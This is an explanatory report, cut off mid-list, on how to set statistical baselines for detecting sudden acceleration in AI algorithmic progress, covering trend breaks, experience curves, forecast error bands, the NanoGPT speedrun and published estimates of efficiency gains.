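# Setting a Baseline for Detecting Sudden Acceleration in AI Algorithmic Progress

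## What a baseline and a sudden acceleration are

Broadly, AI systems improve because developers use more computation to train them and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computation. A sudden acceleration is a rise in the pace of this improvement that is too large to be ordinary variation. A baseline is a stated expectation of future progress, with a metric, a reference period, a growth curve and a range of normal error. Without one, an observer cannot tell an unusually good release from a faster trend.

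Much of the interest in sudden acceleration comes from a possible feedback loop. AI companies already use AI systems to write code and generate training data for their next systems. If this help made research faster, better systems would arrive sooner and speed up the research again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether better software alone could sustain the loop while computer hardware stays fixed. Diminishing returns work against the loop because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Forethought concludes from past rates of software improvement and growth in research effort that the loop could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, although months-long training runs and scarce computing power for experiments would slow it.

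Many specialists doubt this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid movement towards full automation or slower progress that levels off early. Toner and colleagues caution that new data may not settle the dispute, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works. They also describe a scenario in which progress speeds up enormously inside companies while outsiders see little of it.

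The detection delay is the time between a real break in the pace of progress and the report of it. A warning is useful only if this delay is short. If the pace doubles and a test takes six months to detect the change, developers will already have made what used to be a year's progress.

### The units of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) approximates a language model's training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training data therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives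 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020) and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (March 2023).

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. If reaching a test score took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and a better method needs half that today, algorithms have become twice as efficient. Forethought cites an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

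Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a reference year. If a developer triples its training compute in a year when algorithms also become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows ninefold. If training compute stays fixed and the compute needed for a given level of performance halves each year, as *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) puts it, effective compute doubles every 12 months.

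The two factors are hard to separate in real data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers extrapolated evidence that most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations, the switch from older networks to the transformer architecture and a new balance between model size and quantity of data. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so a burst of spending on larger runs could look like faster algorithmic progress even if nobody had discovered anything new.

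A frontier model is one that exceeds every earlier model on the chosen metric. If four models come out in turn with scores of 120, 126, 124 and 131, and no earlier model had reached 120, all but the third are frontier models.

Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its present rate of growth. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, originally estimated that the time horizon of AI models doubled every seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* converts this to growth of about 3.3 times a year.

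### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Steady exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year. A quantity that triples annually goes 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, and its yearly gain rises from 2 to 54. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so these points fall on a straight line. The yearly gains keep growing, but the growth rate is constant, so this is not an acceleration in the sense used here. An acceleration makes the line steeper, which means the doubling time gets shorter.

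Doubling the rate of progress therefore squares the yearly growth factor. Anthropic's safety policy gives an example, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate produces 81-fold growth rather than 18-fold, because two normal years of progress happen in one.

Some measures already behave like logarithms. A capability index gives each model one score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks (standardised tests) of differing difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on its index rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Steady progress on such an index means a gain of a constant number of points per year, which is a straight line on an ordinary axis.

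### Four patterns

An invented capability index starts at 100 and has an upward trend of 10 points a year. Individual scores normally land within 2 points of the trend. The table compares that trend with four possible histories. The last three leave out the noise so that their shapes are visible.

| Year | Trend | Noise around the trend | Jump | Slope change | Gradual curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
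| 0 | 100 | 101 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 109 | 110 | 110 | 107 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 120 | 120 | 116 |
| 3 | 130 | 129 | 130 | 130 | 127 |
| 4 | 140 | 141 | 150 | 150 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 148 | 160 | 170 | 155 |
| 6 | 160 | 161 | 170 | 190 | 172 |

In the noisy series, the index gains 7 points in year 3 and 12 points in year 4. A reader who compared only those two gains would conclude that progress had sped up by 70%, although every score lies within 2 points of an unchanged trend line.

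A jump is a one-off rise in level, after which the old rate of progress may resume. Here the index gains 20 points in year 4 and then returns to 10 a year, so it stays one year ahead of the old trend. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. In that case the index gains 20 points every year from year 4 on, and by year 6 it is three years ahead. Its slope ratio, the rate after the chosen date divided by the rate before it, is 2. The jump and the slope change produce identical scores up to year 4, so no statistical method can tell them apart before the year 5 score arrives.

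The same ambiguity came up in November 2026, after METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi concedes that, from the company's public models alone, one could argue for a single step at Claude Mythos with no other change of rate. He argues that the scores of newer, unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, insiders could tell a single step from a change of rate at a time when people outside the company could not.

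A series that curves gradually has no break date. In the last column, the yearly gain climbs from 7 points to 17 in equal steps, but fitting two straight lines can easily make it look as if there is a break. Splitting the series at year 2 gives slopes of 8 and 14 points a year, and splitting it at year 4 gives 10 and 16. Both splits suggest a substantial speed-up at the chosen year, although the yearly gain rose no more then than at any other time.

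Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows how such a curve can arise. The combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart, yet it grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. Todd attributes this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing 10 times a year and OpenAI 3 to 4 times. The total's growth rate can rise in this way even if each company's growth rate stays constant.

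Residuals, the gaps between the data and a fitted line, can give a first hint that one straight line is wrong. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, found residuals that were negative in the middle of its period and positive at both ends. A sudden change in slope and a smooth upward bend both produce this pattern, so the residuals can't be used to distinguish them. In a second *TasteVal* series, the strongest candidate for a break was 11 December 2025, but a series with no break would produce a candidate at least as strong about 12% of the time, and *TasteVal* kept a single line.

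Curves can also bend downwards. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted flattening curves to METR's time-horizon data, one for the underlying models and one for the added skill of reasoning, and projected a plateau in the near future without another breakthrough. Anthropic's models had shown no plateau by October 2026, when METR's study ended. The paper's more durable point is that a short stretch of data can fit both an exponential and the lower half of an S-shaped curve.

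Analysts usually fit several shapes to the data and compare them. For training compute, Epoch AI tried a simple exponential, one with a kink, one with a gap, and a hyperbolic curve that steepens continuously. For notable models from 2010 to May 2024, none of the alternatives robustly beat the simple exponential. For the ten largest models at any time, a break around 2018, after which growth slowed, fitted much better. A gap and a kink can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the best description of three out of four capability metrics was a jump plus a trend two to three times as fast, both arriving with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Several smooth curves did nearly as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

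### Whether, how much and why

A claim that AI progress has accelerated involves three questions: whether the trend changed, whether the change is large enough to matter, and what caused it. Comparing new scores with the baseline's normal error tests whether the trend changed. Whether the change matters depends on a threshold, such as those in AI developers' safety policies. Finding the cause requires information about staffing, computing budgets and the use of AI inside the laboratory, which benchmark scores do not contain.

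The detector that Ho and colleagues built counts an acceleration as detected only when the slope ratio exceeds a set value, in this case 2. This merges the question of whether progress sped up with the question of whether it sped up enough to matter. On real data, the detector placed a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the threshold. A reader who saw only "not detected" would have missed a near-doubling in the pace of AI progress. The opposite mistake is possible when data are plentiful, because a slope ratio of 1.1 can then be statistically secure but of little practical interest.

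The cause is usually the hardest of the three to establish. Epoch AI found strong evidence that growth in the compute of the largest models slowed around 2018, but said it lacked the information to explain why. The later speed-up has too many candidate explanations, because within the same few months developers began to use more computation when running models, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and visible reasoning steps.

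In its study of Anthropic, METR asked whether the growth of the company's internal capabilities had accelerated and, separately, how much of this was due to AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's findings that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This AI-attributable acceleration is the share of a speed-up that comes from AI systems doing AI research, rather than from more staff, more compute or human discoveries.

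Only this share bears directly on the feedback loop. But Anterola and colleagues point out that faster progress, whatever its cause, raises other risks, such as misuse in cyberattacks. A large and well-established acceleration can therefore justify precautions before anyone has explained it.

### The parts of a complete baseline

A baseline has six parts, and changing any of them can create or remove a break:

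- The metric, such as a capability index, a time horizon or the compute needed for a fixed score.
- The models that count. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis by default takes only models that beat every earlier release, while its study of training compute takes the ten largest at any time. In the compute study, leaving out two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, moves the estimated growth since 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year.
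- The reference period. Anterola and colleagues insist on fixed dates, because a baseline that keeps absorbing new data rises along with the acceleration. If the rate of progress grew by 20% every year, a comparison with the previous year would always give a ratio of 1.2, while a comparison with a fixed starting year would pass 2 after four years.
- The curve. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is the usual choice. An experience curve, which ties performance to cumulative effort instead of the calendar, is another.
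- The range of normal error. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts the doubling time of effective compute from better algorithms at 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. A later estimate of six months would sound like a speed-up and still lie inside that range.
- The decision rule, which states what result will count as a break.

For the invented index, a full baseline might consist of the best model's index score each year, a reference period of years 0 to 3, a straight-line trend of 10 points a year, a normal error of 2 points, and a rule that reports a break whenever two scores in a row are more than 4 points above the line. Applied to the table, this rule reports no break in the noisy series. It reports a break in year 5 for both the jump and the slope change, without distinguishing them, and in year 6 for the gradual curve, although that series has no break. Acting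 on a single high score would catch the jump and the slope change a year earlier, but one unusually high result could then be reported as a break. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it reports a break when none has occurred. This rate averaged 38% for the detector of Ho and colleagues on simulated data with no acceleration.

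## Learning curves and experience curves as models of steady progress

A trend line on a calendar axis treats progress as something that arrives with time. An older way of describing steady improvement relates it to the amount of work already done. In 1936 Theodore Wright studied the manufacture of aeroplanes and proposed that the cost of a unit falls as a power of the number of units made so far:

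C = a × Z^(−w)

Here C is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production, a is a constant that sets the scale, and w is the Wright exponent, which determines how steeply cost falls. This relation is called a learning curve, an experience curve or Wright's law, and on logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −w. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so an exponent of 0.33 means a fall of about 20% per doubling, the figure that early studies tended to report. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, think that figure almost surely reflects biased samples, though their own estimate for solar modules is close to it, at 23% per doubling (an exponent of 0.38).

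In its best-known form, Moore's law is the prediction by Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised version applies to the cost of any technology and depends on time alone:

C = b × e^(−kt)

Here t is time in years, b is the cost at the start, and k is the logarithmic rate at which cost falls. If k is 0.10, the cost is multiplied by e^(−0.10) each year, a fall of about 9.5%.

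### Why the two laws look alike

As explanations, the laws are rivals. Under Wright's law, improvement comes from making things and stops if production stops. Under Moore's law, it continues regardless. Yet cost records rarely favour one over the other, for a reason that Devendra Sahal, who studied technological innovation, pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

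Z = Z₀ × e^(gt)

Substituting this into Wright's law gives

C = a × (Z₀ × e^(gt))^(−w) = (a × Z₀^(−w)) × e^(−wgt)

The part in brackets is constant, so cost falls exponentially with time at rate k = w × g, which is Moore's law. Solar modules fit this identity closely. Lafond and colleagues estimated that cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and that the Wright exponent was 0.380. The product is 0.121, the same rate obtained by fitting cost directly against time.

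The argument holds only if production grows exponentially, which it usually does. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) found roughly exponential growth in cumulative production for almost all of the 62 technologies it studied, although some of the series were short and noisy. If Wright's law is the correct model, a straight-line trend over time results from steadily growing effort and will last only as long as that growth does.

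### A break in time need not be a break in learning

In a hypothetical research field, the compute needed to reach a fixed test score follows an experience curve with an exponent of 0.5. For three years, cumulative research effort doubles annually and the compute needed falls by 29% a year. After that, the compute needed falls by 50% a year. Two different histories of effort would produce exactly this record.

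| Year | Compute needed | Cumulative effort if effort sped up | Cumulative effort if learning sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 71 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 35 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 18 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 128 | 32 |

An observer who knows only the compute figures finds a slope ratio of 2 after year 3 but cannot tell whether effort or learning sped up. If effort sped up, cumulative effort went from doubling to quadrupling each year, which doubled its logarithmic growth rate. Each doubling of effort still cuts the compute by 29%, so the experience curve has no break. If learning sped up, cumulative effort kept doubling each year, but each doubling began to cut the compute by 50%. The exponent rose from 0.5 to 1, so the experience curve has a kink at year 3.

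If the acceleration came from faster growth in effort, the field has to keep quadrupling its cumulative effort every year to hold the new pace, and it will eventually run short of people or money. If it came from faster learning, the old growth in effort is enough to sustain the new pace.

Cumulative effort also responds slowly to a change in yearly effort, which makes a break harder to date. Suppose yearly effort has doubled every year for a long time and then suddenly starts to quadruple. The growth rate of cumulative effort is unchanged at the moment of the switch, then rises to 1.6 times its old value after one year and almost 1.9 times after two. A sudden change in the growth of yearly effort therefore appears in the progress record as a gradual upward bend.

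A one-off doubling of the workforce, followed by growth at the old rate, has nearly the opposite effect. The rate of progress doubles at once, falls to a third above normal within a year, and then gradually returns to normal. Cumulative effort eventually reaches twice what it would have been, so with an exponent of 0.5 the compute needed settles permanently at 29% below the old trend. Plotted against calendar time, this looks like a jump spread over a couple of years.

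All of these examples assume that effort alone drives progress. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, tested that assumption on American military production in the Second World War. The war created the demand, so falling costs were not the main reason factories produced more. Production also rose and then declined, which makes it possible to separate the effect of accumulated experience from that of time (INET Oxford, *INET Researcher Seminar*). Experience and a time trend independent of production contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

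If AI progress also came half from effort and half from the passage of time, doubling the growth rate of effort would raise the rate of progress by half, because the part due to time would not change. The slope ratio would be 1.5, below the threshold of Ho and colleagues' detector. Wartime factories differ greatly from AI laboratories, so the even split may not apply. But if time accounts for part of the progress, a speed-up in effort would be harder to detect in the results.

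### Forecasting the past

Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Their 62 technologies ranged from transistors to beer, with yearly records 10 to 39 years long. They tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others. The first of these was Wright's law with a one-year lag. The second was Goddard's law, which relates cost to current yearly production and so attributes changes in cost entirely to economies of scale. The third combined Wright's law with Goddard's, and the fourth combined Wright's with Moore's.

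Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The statistical case for preferring Wright's law was borderline and mainly concerned how fast errors grew over long horizons. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A model combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When two explanatory variables rise together, a fitted model can divide the effect between them almost arbitrarily, and its forecasts fail when the variables diverge. A baseline for AI that included both a calendar trend and an effort term would run the same risk.

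Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a different statistical model. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, used six years of data for each fit, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law again did only slightly better than Moore's, even though its hindcasts used actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. The two laws usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

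Experience curves and time trends perform almost equally well because cumulative production averages out the yearly ups and downs in production. For primary magnesium, the yearly growth of production had a standard deviation of 0.63 on a logarithmic scale, compared with only 0.21 for cumulative production. When experience grows this steadily with time, no statistical method can learn much from replacing time with experience. An earlier study by Alberth had found experience curves far better than time trends, but Lafond and colleagues obtained results much closer to those of Nagy and colleagues.

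These tests have weaknesses that matter for AI. Most of the data came from published experience curves, and people tend to publish curves for products that improved. The records seldom go back to the first unit, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier experience, and this estimate has a large effect for slow-growing products. This is partly why milk has an exponent of 2.6. The correlation also doesn't show which way causation runs, because a lower price can itself raise production.

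### How wide the forecast band should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a range of normal error for such forecasts from a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

where μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In an ordinary regression line, an unusually good year has no effect on the next one, and costs return to the line. In a random walk the shock stays. Next year's change starts from the new level, so good and bad luck accumulate.

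Two errors build up as the forecast looks further ahead. Over h years, h new shocks arrive, and their combined variance is hK². The drift is also uncertain, because the forecaster estimates it from only m past yearly changes. The variance of this estimate is K²/m, and a mistake in the yearly drift grows in proportion to the horizon, which contributes h²K²/m. Together:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (h + h²/m)

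With five past changes and a horizon of five years, the bracket equals 10, and half of it comes from uncertainty about the trend. With 33 past changes it equals 5.8, and most of it comes from future shocks. A short record also gives a poor estimate of K. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 and raises it by about 7% when m is 33.

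They tested the formula on 53 technologies with statistically significant improvement, using six years of data at a time and horizons of up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon in the predicted way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is autocorrelation, a tendency for above-average years to follow one another and for below-average years to do the same. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction θ of the previous year's. The formula becomes

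variance = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m)]

For long records and distant horizons, this roughly multiplies the earlier variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Farmer and Lafond needed a θ of 0.63 to match the forecast errors they observed, which nearly doubles the variance. Averaging separate estimates for the individual technologies gave only 0.25, and they could not establish whether the model was correctly specified. The larger value is safer for a baseline because it reflects the size of actual forecast errors.

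Solar modules, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. A forecast from 2013 to 2030 has a horizon of 17 years.

1. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about $0.15.
2. The term h + h²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8.
3. With θ at 0.63, the variance is 1.07 and the standard deviation is 1.03 on the logarithmic scale.
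4. Two standard deviations either way correspond to a factor of about 7.9, so the 95% band runs from 2 cents to $1.18.

The central forecast lies 1.65 standard deviations below the 2013 price, which leaves a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Ignoring autocorrelation would lower that chance to just over 1%, so a price that had not fallen in 17 years would look like stronger evidence of a broken trend than it is.

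By the same arithmetic, whether a jump looks abnormal depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Suppose the invented capability index that gains 10 points a year follows a random walk with known shocks of 2 points, and its drift is estimated from the first three yearly changes. One year ahead, two standard deviations are 4.6 points, so a score 10 points above the forecast in year 4 is clearly abnormal. By year 6, two standard deviations are 9.8 points. A score that made a one-off jump in year 4 is still 10 points above the old forecast, barely outside this band, while a score whose slope changed is 30 points above, outside any reasonable band. The fixed margin of 4 points in the simple decision rule for this index would be far too narrow by year 6.

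Some of the technologies had real breaks in trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model them, but the breaks contributed to the hindcast errors and so to the value of θ that matched those errors. They concluded that breaks happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless. But because past breaks helped to widen the forecast band, some new breaks will fall inside it and go undetected.

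Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. A line fitted to the 53 technologies gives a K of about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing was the fastest, with costs falling at a logarithmic rate of 0.84 a year and a K of 0.83. Effective compute from better algorithms, with its estimated doubling time of 8.4 months, would be faster still at 0.99 a year. If the same relation held, its K would be about 0.77, and yearly gains from 1.2-fold to 5.8-fold would be within one standard deviation of the typical 2.7-fold. The relation comes from unit costs and may not hold for algorithms, but it is a reason to distrust narrow error bands around a steep trend.

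Lafond and colleagues extended the error formula to Wright's law. In their version the shocks are deviations from the experience curve, with standard deviation σ, and the variance is

σ² × [h + (h²/m) × r₂²/(r₁² + s²)]

where r₁ is the past growth rate of experience, r₂ is its future growth rate, and s measures how much the past rate fluctuated. If the past was smooth and effort then grows twice as fast, the second term quadruples. With five years of data and a five-year horizon, the bracket rises from 10 to 25, and the band becomes 58% wider. The experience curve can tell an analyst how much extra progress to expect from extra effort, but it does so least precisely when effort surges. Past fluctuations help, because they show how progress responded when effort changed.

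### What counts as experience in AI research

An aircraft factory's experience can be measured by the number of aeroplanes it has made, but an AI laboratory looking for better training methods has no such obvious unit. One could count researcher-hours, experiments, or the compute used in those experiments. A common approach using hours plots algorithmic efficiency against cumulative researcher-hours, with both axes logarithmic. Efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so an upward slope of r on this chart corresponds to a Wright exponent of r.

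The unit used to measure experience can determine whether a learning curve shows a break. Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff constant, starts expanding its computing budget much faster than before, and makes faster progress as a result. Its curve bends when plotted against researcher-hours, because each hour now yields more progress, but may continue unchanged when plotted against experimental compute.

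*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) measures progress by counting records. It starts with speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as quickly as possible, because speedrunning has long and reliable histories, whereas even the busiest AI benchmarks in the paper's data had about 14 successive best results. Across 1,731 world records in 25 speedrunning categories, the typical relative improvement shrank as a power of the number of records already set, with an exponent of about −0.93. At that rate, the tenth improvement is about an eighth as large as the first.

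They fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict the size of later improvements. Its average absolute error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast that records would never improve. This advantage was small but highly consistent. The model also had a lower squared error than a moving average of recent improvements, chosen with hindsight to perform as well as possible, but that difference was not statistically significant.

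The machine-learning data contained 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. After a transformation of the error rates that stops them from bunching up near zero, the improvements shrank more slowly, with an exponent of about −0.57, so the tenth was about a quarter as large as the first. The model predicted the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks with an average absolute error of 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. But a rival model, in which improvements shrink exponentially with each record, did almost as well, with an error of 10.8%. Although diminishing returns were clear, Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* therefore describes the evidence for a power law in machine learning as not definitive.

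The model also gives a rough idea of how surprising a large improvement should be. Erdil and Sevilla estimated that about one in fifty improvements is ten times the recent typical size. With hundreds of benchmarks in use, a few such jumps should occur even if the underlying process hasn't changed, so a search for the most dramatic recent result will usually find one.

The model is of little use for studying sudden accelerations. Some speedrunning series switched from slow progress to fast, but Erdil and Sevilla left these trend breaks out of the model because there were too few to study. They also tried an equation in which progress depends on the resources people put in and how good the record already is, but it fitted the speedrunning data poorly. The number of records is a convenient stand-in for effort, but it is also an output of research. A community that splits one large improvement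 into three submissions appears to have gained three times the experience.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer to measuring real AI research against effort. Participants try to train a small language model to a set standard of text prediction as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors of a specified type. Because the hardware and target stay the same, a faster time reflects better algorithms and code. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes the main rule, a limit of about 124 million active parameters per token, and notes that the organisers keep the architecture, time and training curve of every record-setting model.

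According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, participants cut the record training time from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025. The record barely moved until July 2025, then fell another 20% in three months. One of the later improvements capped each document at 2,048 tokens, so that every training step of 262,144 tokens drew on at least 128 documents. Before the cap, a single document could be up to 70,000 tokens long and supply a quarter of a step's tokens.

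Plotted against calendar time, progress stalled and then suddenly revived. Whether the experience curve also shows a break depends on how many people were working on the problem in the first half of 2025, and how hard. If most participants had stopped and later returned, the curve could be smooth. If they had worked steadily throughout, the revival would mean that the same effort had started to produce more progress.

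Attempts to plot progress against effort have so far been crude. Early informal plots measured effort by lines of code and by GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. They seemed to show progress stalling, but only their performance axis was logarithmic. Even a perfect power law flattens on such a chart, so the flattening was not evidence against one. Another informal fit used logarithmic scales for both the training time and the number of records. It found a slope of −0.80 for the early records and −0.53 after about the twelfth to fifteenth, which means that doubling the number of records would cut the time by 43% in the early phase and 31% in the later one. If the number of records were a good measure of effort, this would be a real break in the experience curve, toward slower progress.

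In an April note, METR (2026) valued the NanoGPT contest because its many contributors give a rough sense of the human effort behind each stage of progress. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* analyzes 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, sorted by the depth of each improvement and the origin of the idea. Wright's law could be tested on these records if the effort behind each one were estimated. Under a power law, the effort needed for the next 1% gain rises in proportion to all the effort spent so far. If the effort needed for each 1% gain stayed flat or fell as total effort grew, that would be a sign of faster learning.

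Even a perfect record of effort in the speedrun might not apply to frontier laboratories. The participants work on a tiny model, so the contest cannot detect innovations that help mainly in larger training runs. In July, METR (2026) made the related point that AI agents may solve textbook or toy problems well but still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms at the frontier.

### Effort inside laboratories is hard to observe

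Companies do not publish the quantities that an experience curve needs, such as how many hours their researchers spend on algorithms or how much compute they use for experiments rather than for training their products. An outsider also has to guess how much experience a company had built up before the data begin. Lafond and colleagues found that this guess strongly affects the curve's exponent for slow-growing products.

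The few figures that companies release can differ widely. METR cites Anthropic's report that its Mythos model multiplied the lines of code merged into the company's software by 8. Self-reported estimates of researchers' productivity gains are about fourfold in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's capabilities and risks, and about twofold in a separate METR survey. Anthropic and METR both urge great caution about their estimates, and METR adds that code output is difficult to translate into research productivity.

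With a Wright exponent of 0.5, a lasting twofold increase in yearly effort would eventually leave the compute needed 29% below its old trend, a fourfold increase 50% below, and an eightfold increase 65% below. An analyst who picks the size of the increase after seeing the results can reconcile almost any speed-up with an unbroken experience curve. Erdil and Sevilla make a similar criticism of models that treat each new record as the best of many random attempts. If the modeller can freely vary both the number of attempts and the distribution they are drawn from, the model can fit any series of records and explains very little.

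A calendar trend avoids these unknowns, and in the hindcasts it performed almost as well as an experience curve while effort grew steadily, so it is the more practical baseline for detecting a change in the pace of progress. But it cannot show whether a company learned faster or worked harder. Telling these apart requires a measure of effort, and because AI systems now do part of the research, even a company with complete records would have to decide whose work to count. Useful help from AI appears as a break in learning if the effort axis includes only human hours, but it may appear as a surge of effort along an unchanged curve if the axis also includes the work of AI systems.

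## How fast AI algorithms have been improving

A calendar baseline for algorithmic progress needs a yearly rate of improvement, and published estimates range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold. Some of this spread is statistical error. The rest arises because researchers use the same term for different quantities, such as the gains from better network designs, the gains from better training data, and the speed at which small models catch up with large ones.

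Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by tracking either the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance or the performance reached with a fixed amount of training compute. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, models of different sizes built by the same method form a rising line, and a better method lifts the line. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the saving in compute, and the vertical distance is the gain in performance. The slope of the lines converts one into the other. If the lines are nearly flat, extra compute improves performance very little, so the old method would need an enormous amount of extra compute to match even a small gain from the new one.

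### Half the compute every eight months

The best-known historical estimate holds performance fixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* draws on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The measure of performance is the loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. The starting point is a scaling law, an equation that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data:

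L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

Here L is the loss, E is a floor that no model can get below, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. N_eff and D_eff are the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. Better algorithms make both grow over time, even if the real numbers N and D stay the same:

N_eff = N × e^(pt) and D_eff = D × e^(qt)

As algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same loss while model size N shrinks at rate p and dataset size D shrinks at rate q. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at rate p + q and halves every ln 2 / (p + q) years. The central estimate is a halving about every 8 months, which corresponds to a p + q of about 1.04 and a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year.

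The 90% interval around the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to progress of between 64 and 1.5 times per year. The 95% interval for the same kind of estimate is much narrower, at 4.5 to 14.3 months, so anyone setting a baseline has to state which interval they are using. If the rate doubled, from a halving every 8 months to one every 4, the new rate would fall outside the narrower interval but well inside the wider one.

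The uncertainty is large because models grew bigger and better at the same time. Epoch AI's summary of *Algorithmic progress in language models* plots 231 models but notes that the chart doesn't make clear how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from efficiency. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this overlap might cut the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 by about a factor of ten. Spread over 11 years, that cut would lower the yearly gain from about 2.5 times to 2.0 times, which reduces the logarithmic rate by less than a quarter.

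### Estimates from capability scores

Loss on a fixed text does not reflect skills that models acquire after pre-training. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated algorithmic progress from the scores on their capability index. They relate a model's score C to its training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the algorithms, meaning whatever capability compute does not explain. The calculation has three steps:

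1. Find families of models that share the same data and algorithms but differ in size. Within a family b is constant, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k.
2. Use this k to calculate b = C − k × log F for other models, and measure how fast b rises among those at the frontier.
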